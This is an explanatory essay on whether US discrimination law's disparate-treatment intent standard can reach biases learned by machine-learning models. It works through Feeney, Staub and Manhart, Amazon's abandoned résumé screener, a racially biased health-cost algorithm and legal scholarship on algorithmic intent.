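# Whether discrimination law's intent requirement can apply to what machine learning systems learn

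## The two tests of discrimination law and what a trained model learns

Discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, landlords and public bodies from making certain decisions based on protected characteristics, such as race, sex, age or disability. In the United States, a person can generally bring one of two kinds of claim. In a disparate treatment claim, the claimant argues that someone intentionally treated them worse because of a protected characteristic. In a disparate impact claim, the claimant argues that a practice that looks neutral shuts out one group far more than another without adequate justification, but does not have to prove that anybody intended this.

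Courts developed both tests with human decision-makers in mind. Some employers now use a machine-learning model for the first screening of job applications. A computer derives the model's rules from records of past cases, instead of a person writing them. Such a model can come to rely on sex or race, or on a proxy for either, without anyone programming it to.

Suppose a woman applies for a job as a warehouse supervisor, and screening software that the employer bought from a vendor scores her application at 41 out of 100. The employer interviews only people who score above 60, so she gets a rejection by form email. Nobody at either company read her application. The same application from a man would have scored 65. Sex is then part of the explanation for her rejection, but it is hard to say whose reason it was. The developer (the vendor) built the model and picked the records it learned from.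 The deployer (the employer) bought the model and set the cut-off. The model produced the score. A court looking for intent has to find it in the developer, the deployer, the model, or some combination of them.

### Intent means "because of"

The standard definition of intent comes from a case about a hiring preference for veterans. Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam above almost everyone else who passed, whatever their scores. Helen Feeney, a state employee who was not a veteran, got the second-highest score on a 1971 exam for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners but ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. Two years later she got the third-highest score on another exam and ranked behind twelve male veterans, eleven of whom had scored lower. Over 98% of the state's veterans were men. Feeney sued under the Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution, which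 binds state governments.

In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), seven of the Supreme Court's nine justices held that a discriminatory purpose requires the decision-maker to have chosen or reaffirmed a course of action at least partly "because of" its adverse effects on a group, and not merely "in spite of" them. They accepted that the legislators must have known what the preference would do to women. But they rejected a lower-court judge's argument that the exclusion of women could not be called unintended because it followed inevitably from the preference. Inevitable harm to a group can support a strong inference that the harm was intended, but the majority called that inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof", and the history of the Massachusetts law was evidence against it.

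Intent therefore requires more than knowledge, but it does not require animus, meaning hostility to a group. An employer who keeps women off the night shift because he worries about their walk home still acts because of sex. Having a further motive is no defense either. A firm that refuses to send women to clients who prefer dealing with men may only want to make money, but it still uses sex to decide. Economists call one variety of this statistical discrimination, which means using group membership to predict something else, such as how long a person will stay in the job, without hostility to the group. This variety is especially relevant here because a screening model also predicts one thing from another.

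*Feeney* is a constitutional case about a legislature, but lower courts have also drawn on its formula in cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII is the main federal statute on job discrimination. It forbids employers, including private ones, to discriminate "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

Judges do not always have to look for a discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court explained in *Feeney* that a rule that explicitly sorts people by race is presumptively invalid whatever its stated purpose, and so is a neutrally worded rule that is an obvious pretext for doing so. A court looks for a hidden purpose only after deciding that the rule is neutral in substance as well as wording. The veterans' preference passed as neutral partly because it also disadvantaged so many men. Justice Stevens counted 1,867,000 of them, against 2,954,000 women,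 and doubted that asking whether a rule is neutral really differs from asking whether it has a hidden purpose. Justice Marshall, dissenting, argued that a legislature can want both to help veterans and to keep women in their place. Until 1971, Massachusetts had exempted from the preference any job "especially calling for women", which in practice meant clerical and secretarial work. Marshall would have made the state prove that sex played no part.

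In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court considered a test of verbal skill for police recruits in the District of Columbia. Black applicants failed it at four times the rate of white applicants, but nobody alleged that the department meant to exclude them. The Court held that a disparity alone does not violate the Constitution. It also found that the surrounding facts weighed against inferring a discriminatory purpose: 44% of recent recruits were Black, the department had made special efforts to recruit Black officers, and the test bore some relation to the training course. The Court added that judges may often infer purpose from all the facts together, including the disparity, and that some outcomes are so hard to explain on nonracial grounds that the disparity nearly proves purpose by itself. Its example was the total exclusion of Black citizens from jury pools.

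A year later came the case that lawyers still mine for its list of evidence, *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A Chicago suburb in which 27 of some 64,000 residents were Black had refused to rezone land for racially integrated, lower-cost housing. The challengers lost because they had not shown that race was a motivating factor. The factors the justices told courts to examine were:

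- how unevenly the decision falls on different groups
- its historical background
- the sequence of events that led up to it
- departures from the usual procedure, or from the criteria the body normally applies
- what its members said at the time, in minutes, reports or statements

Apart from the uneven effect itself, these are traces that people leave when they deliberate. A vendor and an employer leave many, such as emails, test reports, or a decision to keep a feature after an engineer objected to it. A model leaves no such records, but an investigator can examine the large set of numbers it consists of and rerun it on altered applications any number of times.

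That chance matters a good deal because direct evidence of motive is rare even in cases against people. A Stanford AI Lab post explaining the law to machine-learning researchers describes how a disparate treatment claim usually proceeds. The claimant presents enough evidence to raise a suspicion of discrimination, the employer offers another explanation, and the claimant tries to show that the explanation is a pretext. Much of the evidence comes from comparing how the employer treated different workers. If an employer fires a Black worker accused of theft but only suspends white workers accused of the same thing, the difference suggests a racial motive unless the employer can account for it.

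An experimenter can test software with simulated users who are more closely matched than any two human applicants. The Stanford AI Lab describes a study in which Datta and colleagues opened 1,000 fresh browser sessions, randomly assigned them to two groups, and set the gender in Google's ad settings to male for one group and female for the other. Every session then visited the same 100 employment websites. An ad for a career-change service appeared 1,816 times to the male group and 311 times to the female group. The counts don't show whether an advertiser had asked for men or Google's system had learned that men were the better audience, which a court would need to know under *Feeney*.

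### Disparate impact in three steps

The rejected applicant has another route, which began with the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina power company, required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs that only white employees had formerly held. Both requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate. A lower court found that the company did not intend to discriminate, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Supreme Court still ruled unanimously for the workers. Nobody had studied whether the diploma or the test related to the work, and employees who had neither continued to do the same jobs satisfactorily. The Court wrote that good intent does not redeem procedures that operate as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and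 do not measure ability to do the job.

Congress wrote disparate impact liability into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, partly to undo a 1989 decision that had put the burden of persuasion on claimants when an employer offered a business justification. A claim under the Act has three steps.

**Disparity.** The claimant identifies a particular employment practice and shows that it causes a disparate impact. A rough yardstick is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group, and treats a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose that 200 men and 150 women apply to the warehouse, and the software puts 120 of the men and 60 of the women above the cut-off:

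- men: 120 / 200 = 60%
- women: 60 / 150 = 40%
- ratio: 40 / 60 = 0.67, which is below 0.80

The women's rate would have had to reach 48%, or 72 women, to meet the yardstick. The yardstick is a rule of thumb, and with small numbers a ratio like this can arise by chance.

**Business necessity.** The employer must then show that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity. Title VII defines neither phrase. For a screening model, the employer would want evidence that high scorers make better supervisors. Evidence that the model accurately predicts the next entry in the company's hiring records would be weaker, because those records may have little to do with who does the job well.

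**Less discriminatory alternative.** If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by pointing to another practice that would serve the employer equally well with a smaller disparity, but that the employer refuses to adopt. Here, that practice might be a different cut-off or a different model trained on the same records.

Disparate impact requires no proof of anyone's state of mind, so it seems the natural choice for a claim against software, but it is under attack. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel said in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that disparate impact should lead to liability only where the effects suggest likely intentional discrimination. It also called the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional, though they were still in effect then. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has sent the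 White House a proposal to rescind the Guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The opinion does not have the force of law, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, and employers can still lose a disparate impact case. Even so, a claimant in late 2026 has more reason than before to ask whether she could prove intent.

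### What training does

Training starts with a table. Each row is a past applicant. Most of the columns hold features, the facts that the model will get to see: years of experience, test scores, home address. One column holds the target variable, the recorded outcome that the model should predict, for instance whether a manager hired the person. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, a handful in a simple model and billions in a large neural network. A simple one might look like this:

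score = w₁ × experience + w₂ × test result + w₃ × distance from the warehouse + b

A computer runs the formula on the rows, compares the scores with the recorded outcomes, and adjusts the numbers w₁, w₂, w₃ and b to reduce the error. This error is the training objective, often the average squared difference between the scores and the recorded outcomes. The computer repeats these steps until the error stops falling, without checking why a feature helps reduce it.

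In an extreme example from the Stanford AI Lab, a bank wants to predict its customers' incomes and the only feature it has is gender. Suppose half the customers are men, who earn $60,000 on average, and half are women, who earn $50,000. A model that predicts $55,000 for everybody misses each group's average by $5,000. In thousands of dollars, that adds 5² = 25 to the average squared error, on top of the error from the spread of incomes within each group, which no model could predict from gender alone. A model that predicts $60,000 for men and $50,000 for women removes the extra 25, so any training procedure that works will arrive at this second model. The income gap may well be the product of past discrimination, but in the data it is just a pattern that a model can use to lower its error. If the data has other columns, deleting the gender column often doesn't solve the problem, because a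 model can reconstruct gender from the others.

The bank's model does exactly what its training objective rewards, but a model can also end up doing something that its objective didn't single out. Suppose the warehouse's managers used to hire people who did well on a skills test, and those people also happened to live nearby. A formula that rewards skill and one that rewards a short commute then fit the records equally well, so which one training settles on depends on incidental things, such as the form of the model and its starting numbers. Nobody notices the difference until the vendor sells the software in a city where skilled applicants live all over. If training settled on the commute, the model's learned goal, meaning what its behaviour in fact tends to bring about, is a shortlist of people who live nearby, even though its objective was accuracy on past records and its developers wanted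 good supervisors. Where housing is segregated, that shortlist may also be mostly one race.

"Goal" here means a pattern in a model's behaviour. A model can have a goal in this sense without wanting anything, and this causes much of the legal difficulty.

### Developer, deployer or model

The developer is the easiest of the three to fit into existing law. People at the vendor chose the features and the target variable, and if they wrote in a penalty for women, a court can examine their reasons as it would those of the Massachusetts legislators in *Feeney*. Most developers don't write in such a penalty, but they may learn from testing that women score lower and release the product anyway. Under *Feeney*, that looks like acting "in spite of" the effect on women.

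An employer that keeps using the software after seeing the shortlists is in a similar position. *Feeney* covers decisions to reaffirm a policy, so it could matter that an employer learned of the gap and then renewed the contract. The Stanford AI Lab goes further and counts an employer's failure to correct practices that it knew, or should have known, were discriminatory as direct evidence of motive. It suggests that building hiring tools on a language model with known stereotypes might be such evidence. This is hard to reconcile with *Feeney*, where the legislators' awareness of the harm did not amount to purpose.

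Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, deny that a model can hold intent. They argue that intent is a human characteristic, so much of the technical literature is mistaken to equate disparate treatment with the use of a protected characteristic in an algorithm. They also argue that it is unclear whether the concept of intent applies to the non-human parts of a system. If intent is a state of mind, they are surely right that a formula with four numbers in it cannot have intent.

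But courts do not always demand a state of mind beyond the sorting itself. Had the employer's handbook told recruiters to take 24 points off every woman's score, no judge would need to ask what the handbook's authors felt about women. The bank's model contains the equivalent of that line, and a computer put it there. So a good deal turns on whether a court sees a learned dependence on sex as a written rule, which condemns itself, or as a neutral test with a regrettable side effect, which requires a search for somebody's purpose. (In Britain and the European Union the choice matters less, since direct discrimination, the nearest counterpart of disparate treatment, does not require intent.)

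Even a court that took the first view would have to deal with differences of degree. The Supreme Court wrote in *Feeney* that discriminatory intent is "simply not amenable to calibration" and that it either influenced the choice or did not. But a model's dependence on sex can vary in size. It might move the warehouse applicant's score by 24 points or by a fifth of a point, and it might be large for her and close to zero for the next woman who applies.

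## Amazon's résumé tool: a model trained on past hiring decisions

The best-known hiring model that learned to mark women down was Amazon's, which the company began building in 2014 and had abandoned by early 2017. Dastin (2018) reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh wanted software that would pick the best five out of a hundred résumés. They built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained each to recognize some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool gave candidates between one and five stars.

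By 2015 the company had realized that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed, and favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

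The engineers edited the models to make them neutral to the terms they had found, but could not be sure the models wouldn't sort candidates in some other discriminatory way. Because of problems with the underlying data, the tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random. Executives lost hope in the project and disbanded the team.

It is unclear whether any woman was denied a job because of the tool. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

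### Where the bias came from

Dastin reports that the models learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, most of them from men, but does not say what the target variable was. He doesn't quite say that the tool learned from Amazon's hiring decisions, though people often describe it that way. In *Algorithms, Discrimination and the Law*, the law professor Michael Selmi (2021) describes the training data as records of past employees, both successful and unsuccessful. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the ACLU, a civil liberties group, Goodman explains the result by arguing that software that looks for résumés like the ones in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

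These accounts have different legal consequences. If the models only looked for résumés like the earlier ones, a shortage of women among past applicants could explain the penalty, even if no manager was prejudiced. If the models predicted recruiters' decisions or supervisors' ratings, there may have been a prejudiced manager. *Artificial Intelligence and the Challenges of Workplace Discrimination and Privacy* (2021) points out that a model that learns from a biased supervisor's evaluations will make systematically biased predictions.

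An invented example shows how. Suppose a manager at the warehouse used to hire men who scored at least 60 on a skills test, but women only if they scored at least 80. Among past applicants who scored exactly 70 there were 100 men and 100 women, so he hired all of the men and none of the women. The vendor deletes the sex column and trains a model to predict his decisions. The word "women's" appears on 20 of the women's résumés and on none of the men's:

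- with "women's": 0 hired out of 20 = 0%
- without it: 100 hired out of 180 = 56%

Marking the word down therefore reduces the model's error. Now an engineer deletes the word, as Amazon's engineers did. If 60 of the men and 15 of the women used the verb "executed", the model still has something to work with:

- with "executed": 60 hired out of 75 = 80%
- without it: 40 hired out of 125 = 32%

The engineer could go on deleting words for a long time, because the bias is in the decisions that the model has to predict.

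### Whether a manager's motive can carry over

The manager intentionally discriminated against the women he turned away. It is less clear that his motive is also why the model turns away another woman years later. The closest existing rule, known as the "cat's paw" rule, deals with biased subordinates. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011).

Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an Army reservist. His supervisor and her boss resented his military duties. The supervisor gave him a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule that he said did not exist. About three months later, her boss reported that Staub had disobeyed the warning by leaving his desk without telling anyone, which Staub said was false. The hospital's vice president of human resources, who had nothing against reservists, relied on the report, looked through his file and fired him.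 Staub sued under a statute protecting members of the armed services, which the Supreme Court described as very similar to Title VII.

The Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends to cause an adverse employment action such as a dismissal, and proximately causes one. Proximate cause means that the link is direct enough for the law to count. The final decision-maker's own judgment doesn't automatically break that link. Even an independent investigation may not break it if the investigator takes a supervisor's biased report into account without establishing that the dismissal was justified apart from it. So an employer in Amazon's position could not escape liability merely by saying that its recruiters never relied on the rankings alone.

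The warehouse manager's old decisions fit this rule badly. He acted out of bias, but he intended to keep out the women who applied to him, not a stranger whom software would score years later. The Supreme Court said that a biased supervisor is not responsible for a dismissal that was merely a foreseeable consequence of his report. It also thought it "a considerable stretch" to find that discrimination was a motivating factor when the person doing the firing relies on a report without knowing that discrimination prompted it. Many employers that train a model on old personnel records are in much the same position. Causation is doubtful too, because the Court excluded links that are "too remote, purely contingent, or indirect", and training blends one manager's decisions with thousands of others. If the vendor used other companies' records, the manager never worked for the employer that rejected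 the applicant, so he was not its agent.

Suppose instead that the manager knows the warehouse retrains its model every few months on supervisors' ratings, and he marks women down so that fewer will get through. He then intends the later rejections, and the cat's paw rule fits well. He may not even have to want them. In a footnote, the Court cited tort law's definition of intent, which includes results that a person believes are substantially certain to follow from his actions. That standard is looser than the test in *Feeney*, but it covers only the adverse action. A claimant would still have to prove that he marked the women down because they were women.

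### Masking and the unintended routes

A manager who skews his ratings to steer a model is doing what Barocas and Selbst (2016) call masking, which means using a model to hide deliberate discrimination. Their essay, *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, to which much of the later legal literature responds, also describes several ways data mining can discriminate without anyone intending it. A company may define a good employee in a way that disadvantages one group, such as someone who stays for years. It may train on examples that prejudiced people labeled, or on records in which a group hardly appears. It may use features, such as a college's reputation, that are too crude to identify a group's strongest members. Or the features that predict good work may track race or sex so closely that any model using them also sorts people by group. Someone who wants to discriminate can exploit any of these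 on purpose, and the result may look unintentional.

One of their examples is a program that a British medical school used to sort applicants. It imitated the decisions of staff who had been racist and sexist, so it was, in a line quoted by the law-review site Jotwell, "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". This is a clearer case than Amazon's of software copying particular people's prejudice, but those who later rely on the software don't necessarily share that prejudice.

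For this reason Barocas and Selbst expected little from disparate treatment. It covers masking, if the claimant can prove it, and companies that openly feed race or sex into their models. But they thought discrimination by data mining is almost always an unintended by-product. That left disparate impact as the best hope for most victims, and they had doubts about that too, because an employer can defend a practice that predicts job performance, and data mining is designed to find such predictors.

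In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), Pauline Kim, also a law professor, agrees that masking poses no puzzle for the law in principle, though it may be hard to prove. She objects to discrimination law's search for a "bad actor" and individual victims. She proposes that courts ask about "classification bias", which occurs when an employer sorts or scores workers in ways that worsen inequality or disadvantage along lines such as race or sex. One company, for example, found that people who lived close to work tended to stay longer. Like the warehouse model that rewarded a short commute, a hiring model that relied on this finding could exclude one race more than another, even if the finding is accurate.

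Kim also argues that the usual defense, that a model is "job related", makes little sense for such models. The defense is circular if "job related" only means that the model's inputs correlate with something about the job, since the developer built the model by looking for correlations. She would ask whether the relationship is causal and reliable. In her reading, Title VII already forbids classification bias, because one provision bars employers from classifying workers in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities. A claimant would then not have to show a motive, but the provision also contains the words "because of", and a court would have to accept that these words do not require a purpose there.

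### Whether software makes discrimination easier to prove

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) is more optimistic than this literature. It is hard to find out why a person made a decision, because people lie about their reasons and often don't know them. The paper argues that software can make those reasons easier to find. It distinguishes the "trainer", the procedure that learns from data, from the "screener", the resulting model that scores applicants. An investigator can rerun the screener on altered applications, and can also look up which data and which objective people gave to the trainer. With this information, she can trace a disparity to the choice of outcome, the inputs or the training sample, or conclude that it comes from disadvantages outside the hiring process.

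With those records, an investigator could have rerun Amazon's 500 models on résumés with and without the word "women's", and looked up the target variable, which Dastin doesn't report. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn that unless companies have a duty to store the training data and the other components, discrimination may become even harder to detect than it is now. If an algorithm has "no ulterior motives", as they also say, then we have to look for intent in the people who built it. Experiments on the models could show that they depended on sex, but not that anybody wanted them to.

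Their proposed remedy for biased data works only when the data include a better measure to check the biased one against. If high-school teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black students, an algorithm with access to race could learn from college grades that these students do better than their letters suggest, and adjust for it. When the bias is in the outcome itself, as with the warehouse manager's decisions, the table contains no better measure.

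Selmi thinks existing law is adequate for such cases. He points out that people caused Amazon's model to discriminate, and says a model should be compared with the recruiters it would replace, whose record is poor. Courts have also dealt with statistical evidence for decades. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), Black agricultural agents in North Carolina earned less than white ones. Agents assigned to tobacco earned more, and virtually all of them were white. Selmi argues that an employer cannot use crop assignments to explain the pay gap if discrimination also determined those assignments. The same reasoning would stop an employer from defending a model's low scores for women by pointing to low ratings from a biased supervisor. Although this would discredit the employer's explanation, a claimant alleging disparate treatment would still need evidence that the people who adopted the model acted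 because of sex.

Selmi's confidence rests mostly on disparate impact, which doesn't require that evidence. He expects employers to have trouble justifying a model they can't explain. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Yunsieg Kim and Eisler (2026) go further and argue that disparate impact law suits algorithms better than it suits people. An algorithm can be rerun, and it applies the same criteria to everyone. It is also "flat", meaning it has no competing motives to disentangle. A single scoring model gives plaintiffs a common practice to challenge, which the women suing over pay and promotion in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) lacked. They failed to win class-action status because thousands of managers had used their discretion in different ways.

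Successful lawsuits are rarer than one would expect if the law fits so well, and Kim and Eisler blame a lack of information. Rejected applicants often don't know that software scored them, and they see only their own result. Kim and Eisler suggest lawsuits by testers who submit invented profiles, mandatory reporting of outcomes by group, and a right for regulators to audit those outcomes.

They defend disparate impact partly as a way to detect hidden intent, which fits poorly with their point about flatness. A manager has motives, so an unexplained gap in his decisions may reveal one. The same gap in a model's scores may come from an unbalanced set of résumés. Better measurement will find more of these gaps, but someone will still have to find out what caused each one.

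### Keeping a biased tool, or refusing to test it

Selmi writes that Amazon dropped its project quickly and never used it for actual hiring. Dastin's dates suggest that Amazon took longer to drop it. The company knew about the problem in 2015 but disbanded the team only around the start of 2017. Recruiters also looked at the tool's recommendations at some point.

Suppose another company learned the same thing about its tool and kept using it. Knowledge alone would not prove intent under *Feeney*, but the legislators in that case had another aim, which was to help veterans. A company whose tool recommends people almost at random has no such explanation. If it knows that the tool is both useless and biased against women, a jury could reasonably suspect that it wants the bias. The suspicion would be stronger if an engineer had offered an equally accurate version without the penalty and managers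 had rejected it for no good reason. Amazon's conduct suggests that it did not want the bias, since its engineers tried to remove the penalties they found and the company eventually abandoned the tool.

Refusing to test is harder to classify. A company that never compares men's and women's scores may not know there is a gap, and it can hardly have adopted a model because of an effect it doesn't know about. A rule based only on intent therefore gives a cautious company some reason not to test. But if the company audits all its other models and skips this one after a complaint, that departure from its usual practice is the kind of evidence the Supreme Court told courts to consider in *Arlington Heights*.

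Justice Alito's separate opinion in *Staub*, which Justice Thomas joined, suggests another. Alito thought the discriminatory motive must belong to whoever makes the decision. But if that official has been warned that information about an employee may be tainted and doesn't investigate, Alito would treat the official as having delegated part of the decision to the people who supplied it. By analogy, an employer that ignored a warning about the warehouse manager's ratings might be liable for the manager's motive. But only two justices took this view, and it still requires a prejudiced person somewhere in the process.

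In *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (2020), employment law scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa proposes a new claim, "discrimination per se", that would let a plaintiff establish intent without identifying a person who meant to discriminate. She models it on a rule about negligence. In an 1889 Minnesota case, a drugstore clerk sold a customer a poison without the label that state law required, and she died after taking it. Breaking a law meant to protect people like her was enough to establish negligence. Ajunwa argues that if the law required employers to audit their hiring software, a willful failure to audit it and correct unlawful bias could count as prima facie evidence of intent. That evidence would suffice unless the employer showed that its practice was not discriminatory.

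Part of Ajunwa's case is that often only the employer has access to the software and its results, much as a landlord knows more than a visitor about the defects in a building. She also points out that employers save a lot of money by automating and already have to supervise human recruiters. She accepts that courts would need time to work out when the doctrine applies. Ajunwa builds on the work of Stephanie Bornstein, another law professor, who would hold employers liable for recklessness if they know that bias may be affecting their decisions and do nothing to prevent it.

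Both proposals would change what intent means. The majority in *Staub* treated discrimination of this kind as an intentional tort, not a negligent or reckless one, and failing to run a test usually looks like carelessness. Ajunwa's presumption would at least remove the advantage of not testing, since an employer with good test results could rebut it far more easily than one with none. But some employers would be liable for intentional discrimination when they had only bought a bad model and never checked it.

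## A pension plan and a health-care algorithm: can a cost predictor intend to discriminate?

In the early 1970s, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power employed about 2,000 women and 10,000 men. It promised each of them a monthly pension for life, based on salary and length of service but not sex. Reliable data, from mortality tables and the department's own experience, showed that its women would live a few years longer than its men on average, and so collect more payments. To cover the difference, and not because any manager was prejudiced, the department deducted 14.84% more from a woman's pay than from a comparable man's. One woman had contributed $18,171.40, including interest on the amounts withheld, while a man in her position would have contributed $12,843.53.

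In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the department's surcharge on women's pension contributions violated Title VII. The majority accepted that women as a class live longer. But the statute protects each "individual", and many women die younger than the average man. Such a woman took home less pay throughout her career because of her sex and received no extra benefit in retirement. The majority found it sufficient that the department would have treated her differently if she had been a man. The justices did not look for a hidden purpose, because the department's rule named the protected characteristic.

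The department argued that it charged for longevity and used sex only to help estimate it. The Court found no evidence that the department had considered anything except sex in calculating the 14.84% figure. Justice Stevens added in a footnote that the schedule separated women from men precisely, but long-lived employees from short-lived ones only imperfectly. A plan with equal contributions instead pays more to employees who actually live longer, which favors women as a group but separates them from men only roughly. Stevens thought such a plan was lawful because even a completely neutral practice will affect some groups more than others.

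Women did cost the plan more, but Title VII has no general defense based on cost. Stevens pointed out that a white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 6.3 years longer than a nonwhite baby, and that nobody could read the statute as allowing different take-home pay because of that difference. The department's good faith mattered only to the remedy. The Court refused to order refunds, partly because conscientious pension administrators might well have assumed that such plans were legal.

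Chief Justice Burger, whose dissent Justice Rehnquist joined, thought employers could not do what the majority required, because nobody knows in advance when an employee will die and sex was the one measurable fact that captured all the reasons, known and unknown, why women outlive men. The majority answered that individual job performance is also hard to predict, and employers may not use sex to predict that either. Five years later, in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1983) applied the same rule to pensions that paid women less each month for equal contributions, even though outside insurers had calculated the payments.

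So statistical discrimination can be disparate treatment even when the statistics are right and nobody dislikes the group. In *Manhart*, Stevens also mentioned that men's heavier smoking might explain much of the gap in lifespans, so looking at smoking instead of sex might be a better way for an employer to predict costs.

### An algorithm that left race out

Many American health systems use commercial software that predicts costs from patients' histories to choose people for "high-risk care management", which gives patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one such algorithm at an academic hospital. It used insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race, to predict each patient's medical spending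 over the following year. The hospital automatically flagged patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3%.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with how ill the patients were. At the cut-off for the program, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same help. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups. But Black patients are less likely to seek or receive care, so they cost less than White patients who are equally ill. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this label bias, which means training a model on a biased stand-in for what its developers would ideally predict.

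The study's best-known result, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of Black patients among those flagged for extra help, comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* wrongly presents the rise as the effect of replacing the cost measure. Changing the target variable had a smaller, though still large, effect. When the researchers trained their own models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group if the model predicted total costs and 26.7% if it predicted active chronic conditions. They also worked with the manufacturer on a version that combined predictions of health and cost, which removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients compared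 with White patients who had the same score.

These results come from one algorithm at one medical center, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, but *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* says the algorithm influences the care of over 70 million people. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* has since tested a method for choosing between target variables with little data, meant to make such problems easier to catch. The method needed only 1,024 patients, balanced by race, to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. But in 2024 there was still no agreed quantitative method for finding out whether models in use were biased, according to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*.

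### Ends, means and side effects

An end is what someone is trying to achieve, and a means is something they do or bring about in order to achieve it. A side effect is a result that doesn't help achieve the end. *Feeney*'s "because of" covers ends and means, while "in spite of" describes a side effect that the decision-maker accepted.

The department's goal was a pension fund that could pay its bills, and charging by sex was its means. Smaller paychecks for women were arguably a side effect, since the fund needed the money but did not need women to be worse off than men. The department's liability in *Manhart* therefore rested on the means it chose and did not depend on anyone wanting women to have less.

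The health-care algorithm's end was to forecast spending accurately, and excluding sick Black patients did nothing to improve the forecast. Race was not part of the training objective, just as sex was not part of what the pension fund had to achieve. But race could still have been a means, if the algorithm inferred it from other facts as a step in predicting cost. Two hypothetical hospitals show the difference.

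At Hospital A, care costs $1,000 a visit for everyone. Black patients with a certain illness average eight visits a year, while equally ill White patients average ten because the White patients live closer to clinics. A model trained on visit counts learns to predict $1,000 per visit. It gives the Black patients lower scores as a by-product of predicting each patient's costs accurately, and adding race as an input would not reduce its error.

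At Hospital B, half the patients are Black and everyone has made eight visits. Doctors then order $9,000 of care for each White patient and $7,000 for each Black patient. A model that sees only the visits predicts $8,000 for everyone and is always wrong by $1,000. Now the developer adds a column for the district where each patient lives. The north is 80% White and the south is 80% Black, and where people live has no other connection with their costs. The best predictions are now:

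- north: 0.8 × $9,000 + 0.2 × $7,000 = $8,600
- south: 0.2 × $9,000 + 0.8 × $7,000 = $7,400

With costs measured in thousands of dollars, using the district lowers the average squared error from 1 to 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 1.6² = 0.64. The district improves the prediction only because it carries information about race. Training has in effect selected race as a means of predicting cost, although the data had no race column.

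The 2019 findings don't show which hospital the real algorithm resembled. One would expect equally good predictions for both races at Hospital A, but also at a version of Hospital B where the model had enough columns to infer race almost perfectly.

### Formal definitions of intention

In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) tries to define intent for software, drawing mostly on English and American criminal law. An agent directly intends a result if it had a choice, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. It also intends any step necessary to reach such a result. Ashton adds oblique intent, which covers side effects the agent is almost certain will follow from its action or from the success of its plan. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the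 passengers to die, but he knows they will if the bomb goes off.

In England, oblique intent, which means foreseeing a result as virtually certain without aiming at it, can be enough for murder. *Feeney*'s test doesn't count it as discriminatory intent, even for a hospital that read the 2019 study and kept using the algorithm unchanged.

One part of Ashton's definition of direct intent is much broader than the test in *Feeney*. Under the definition, an agent aims at a result if it wanted the result or if it had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause that result. Ashton defends this by saying that courts already do it when someone points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires. But the Massachusetts legislators also had alternatives that would have excluded fewer women. Under the second condition, they would have directly intended the exclusion, and the distinction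 between aims and side effects would largely disappear.

Ashton also lists capacities that an agent needs before it can intend anything, including preferences about the state of the world and a causal model for predicting the effects of its actions. A cost predictor does not obviously have either. It turns an insurance record into a number, and nothing in its training teaches it that a low number keeps a patient out of a program.

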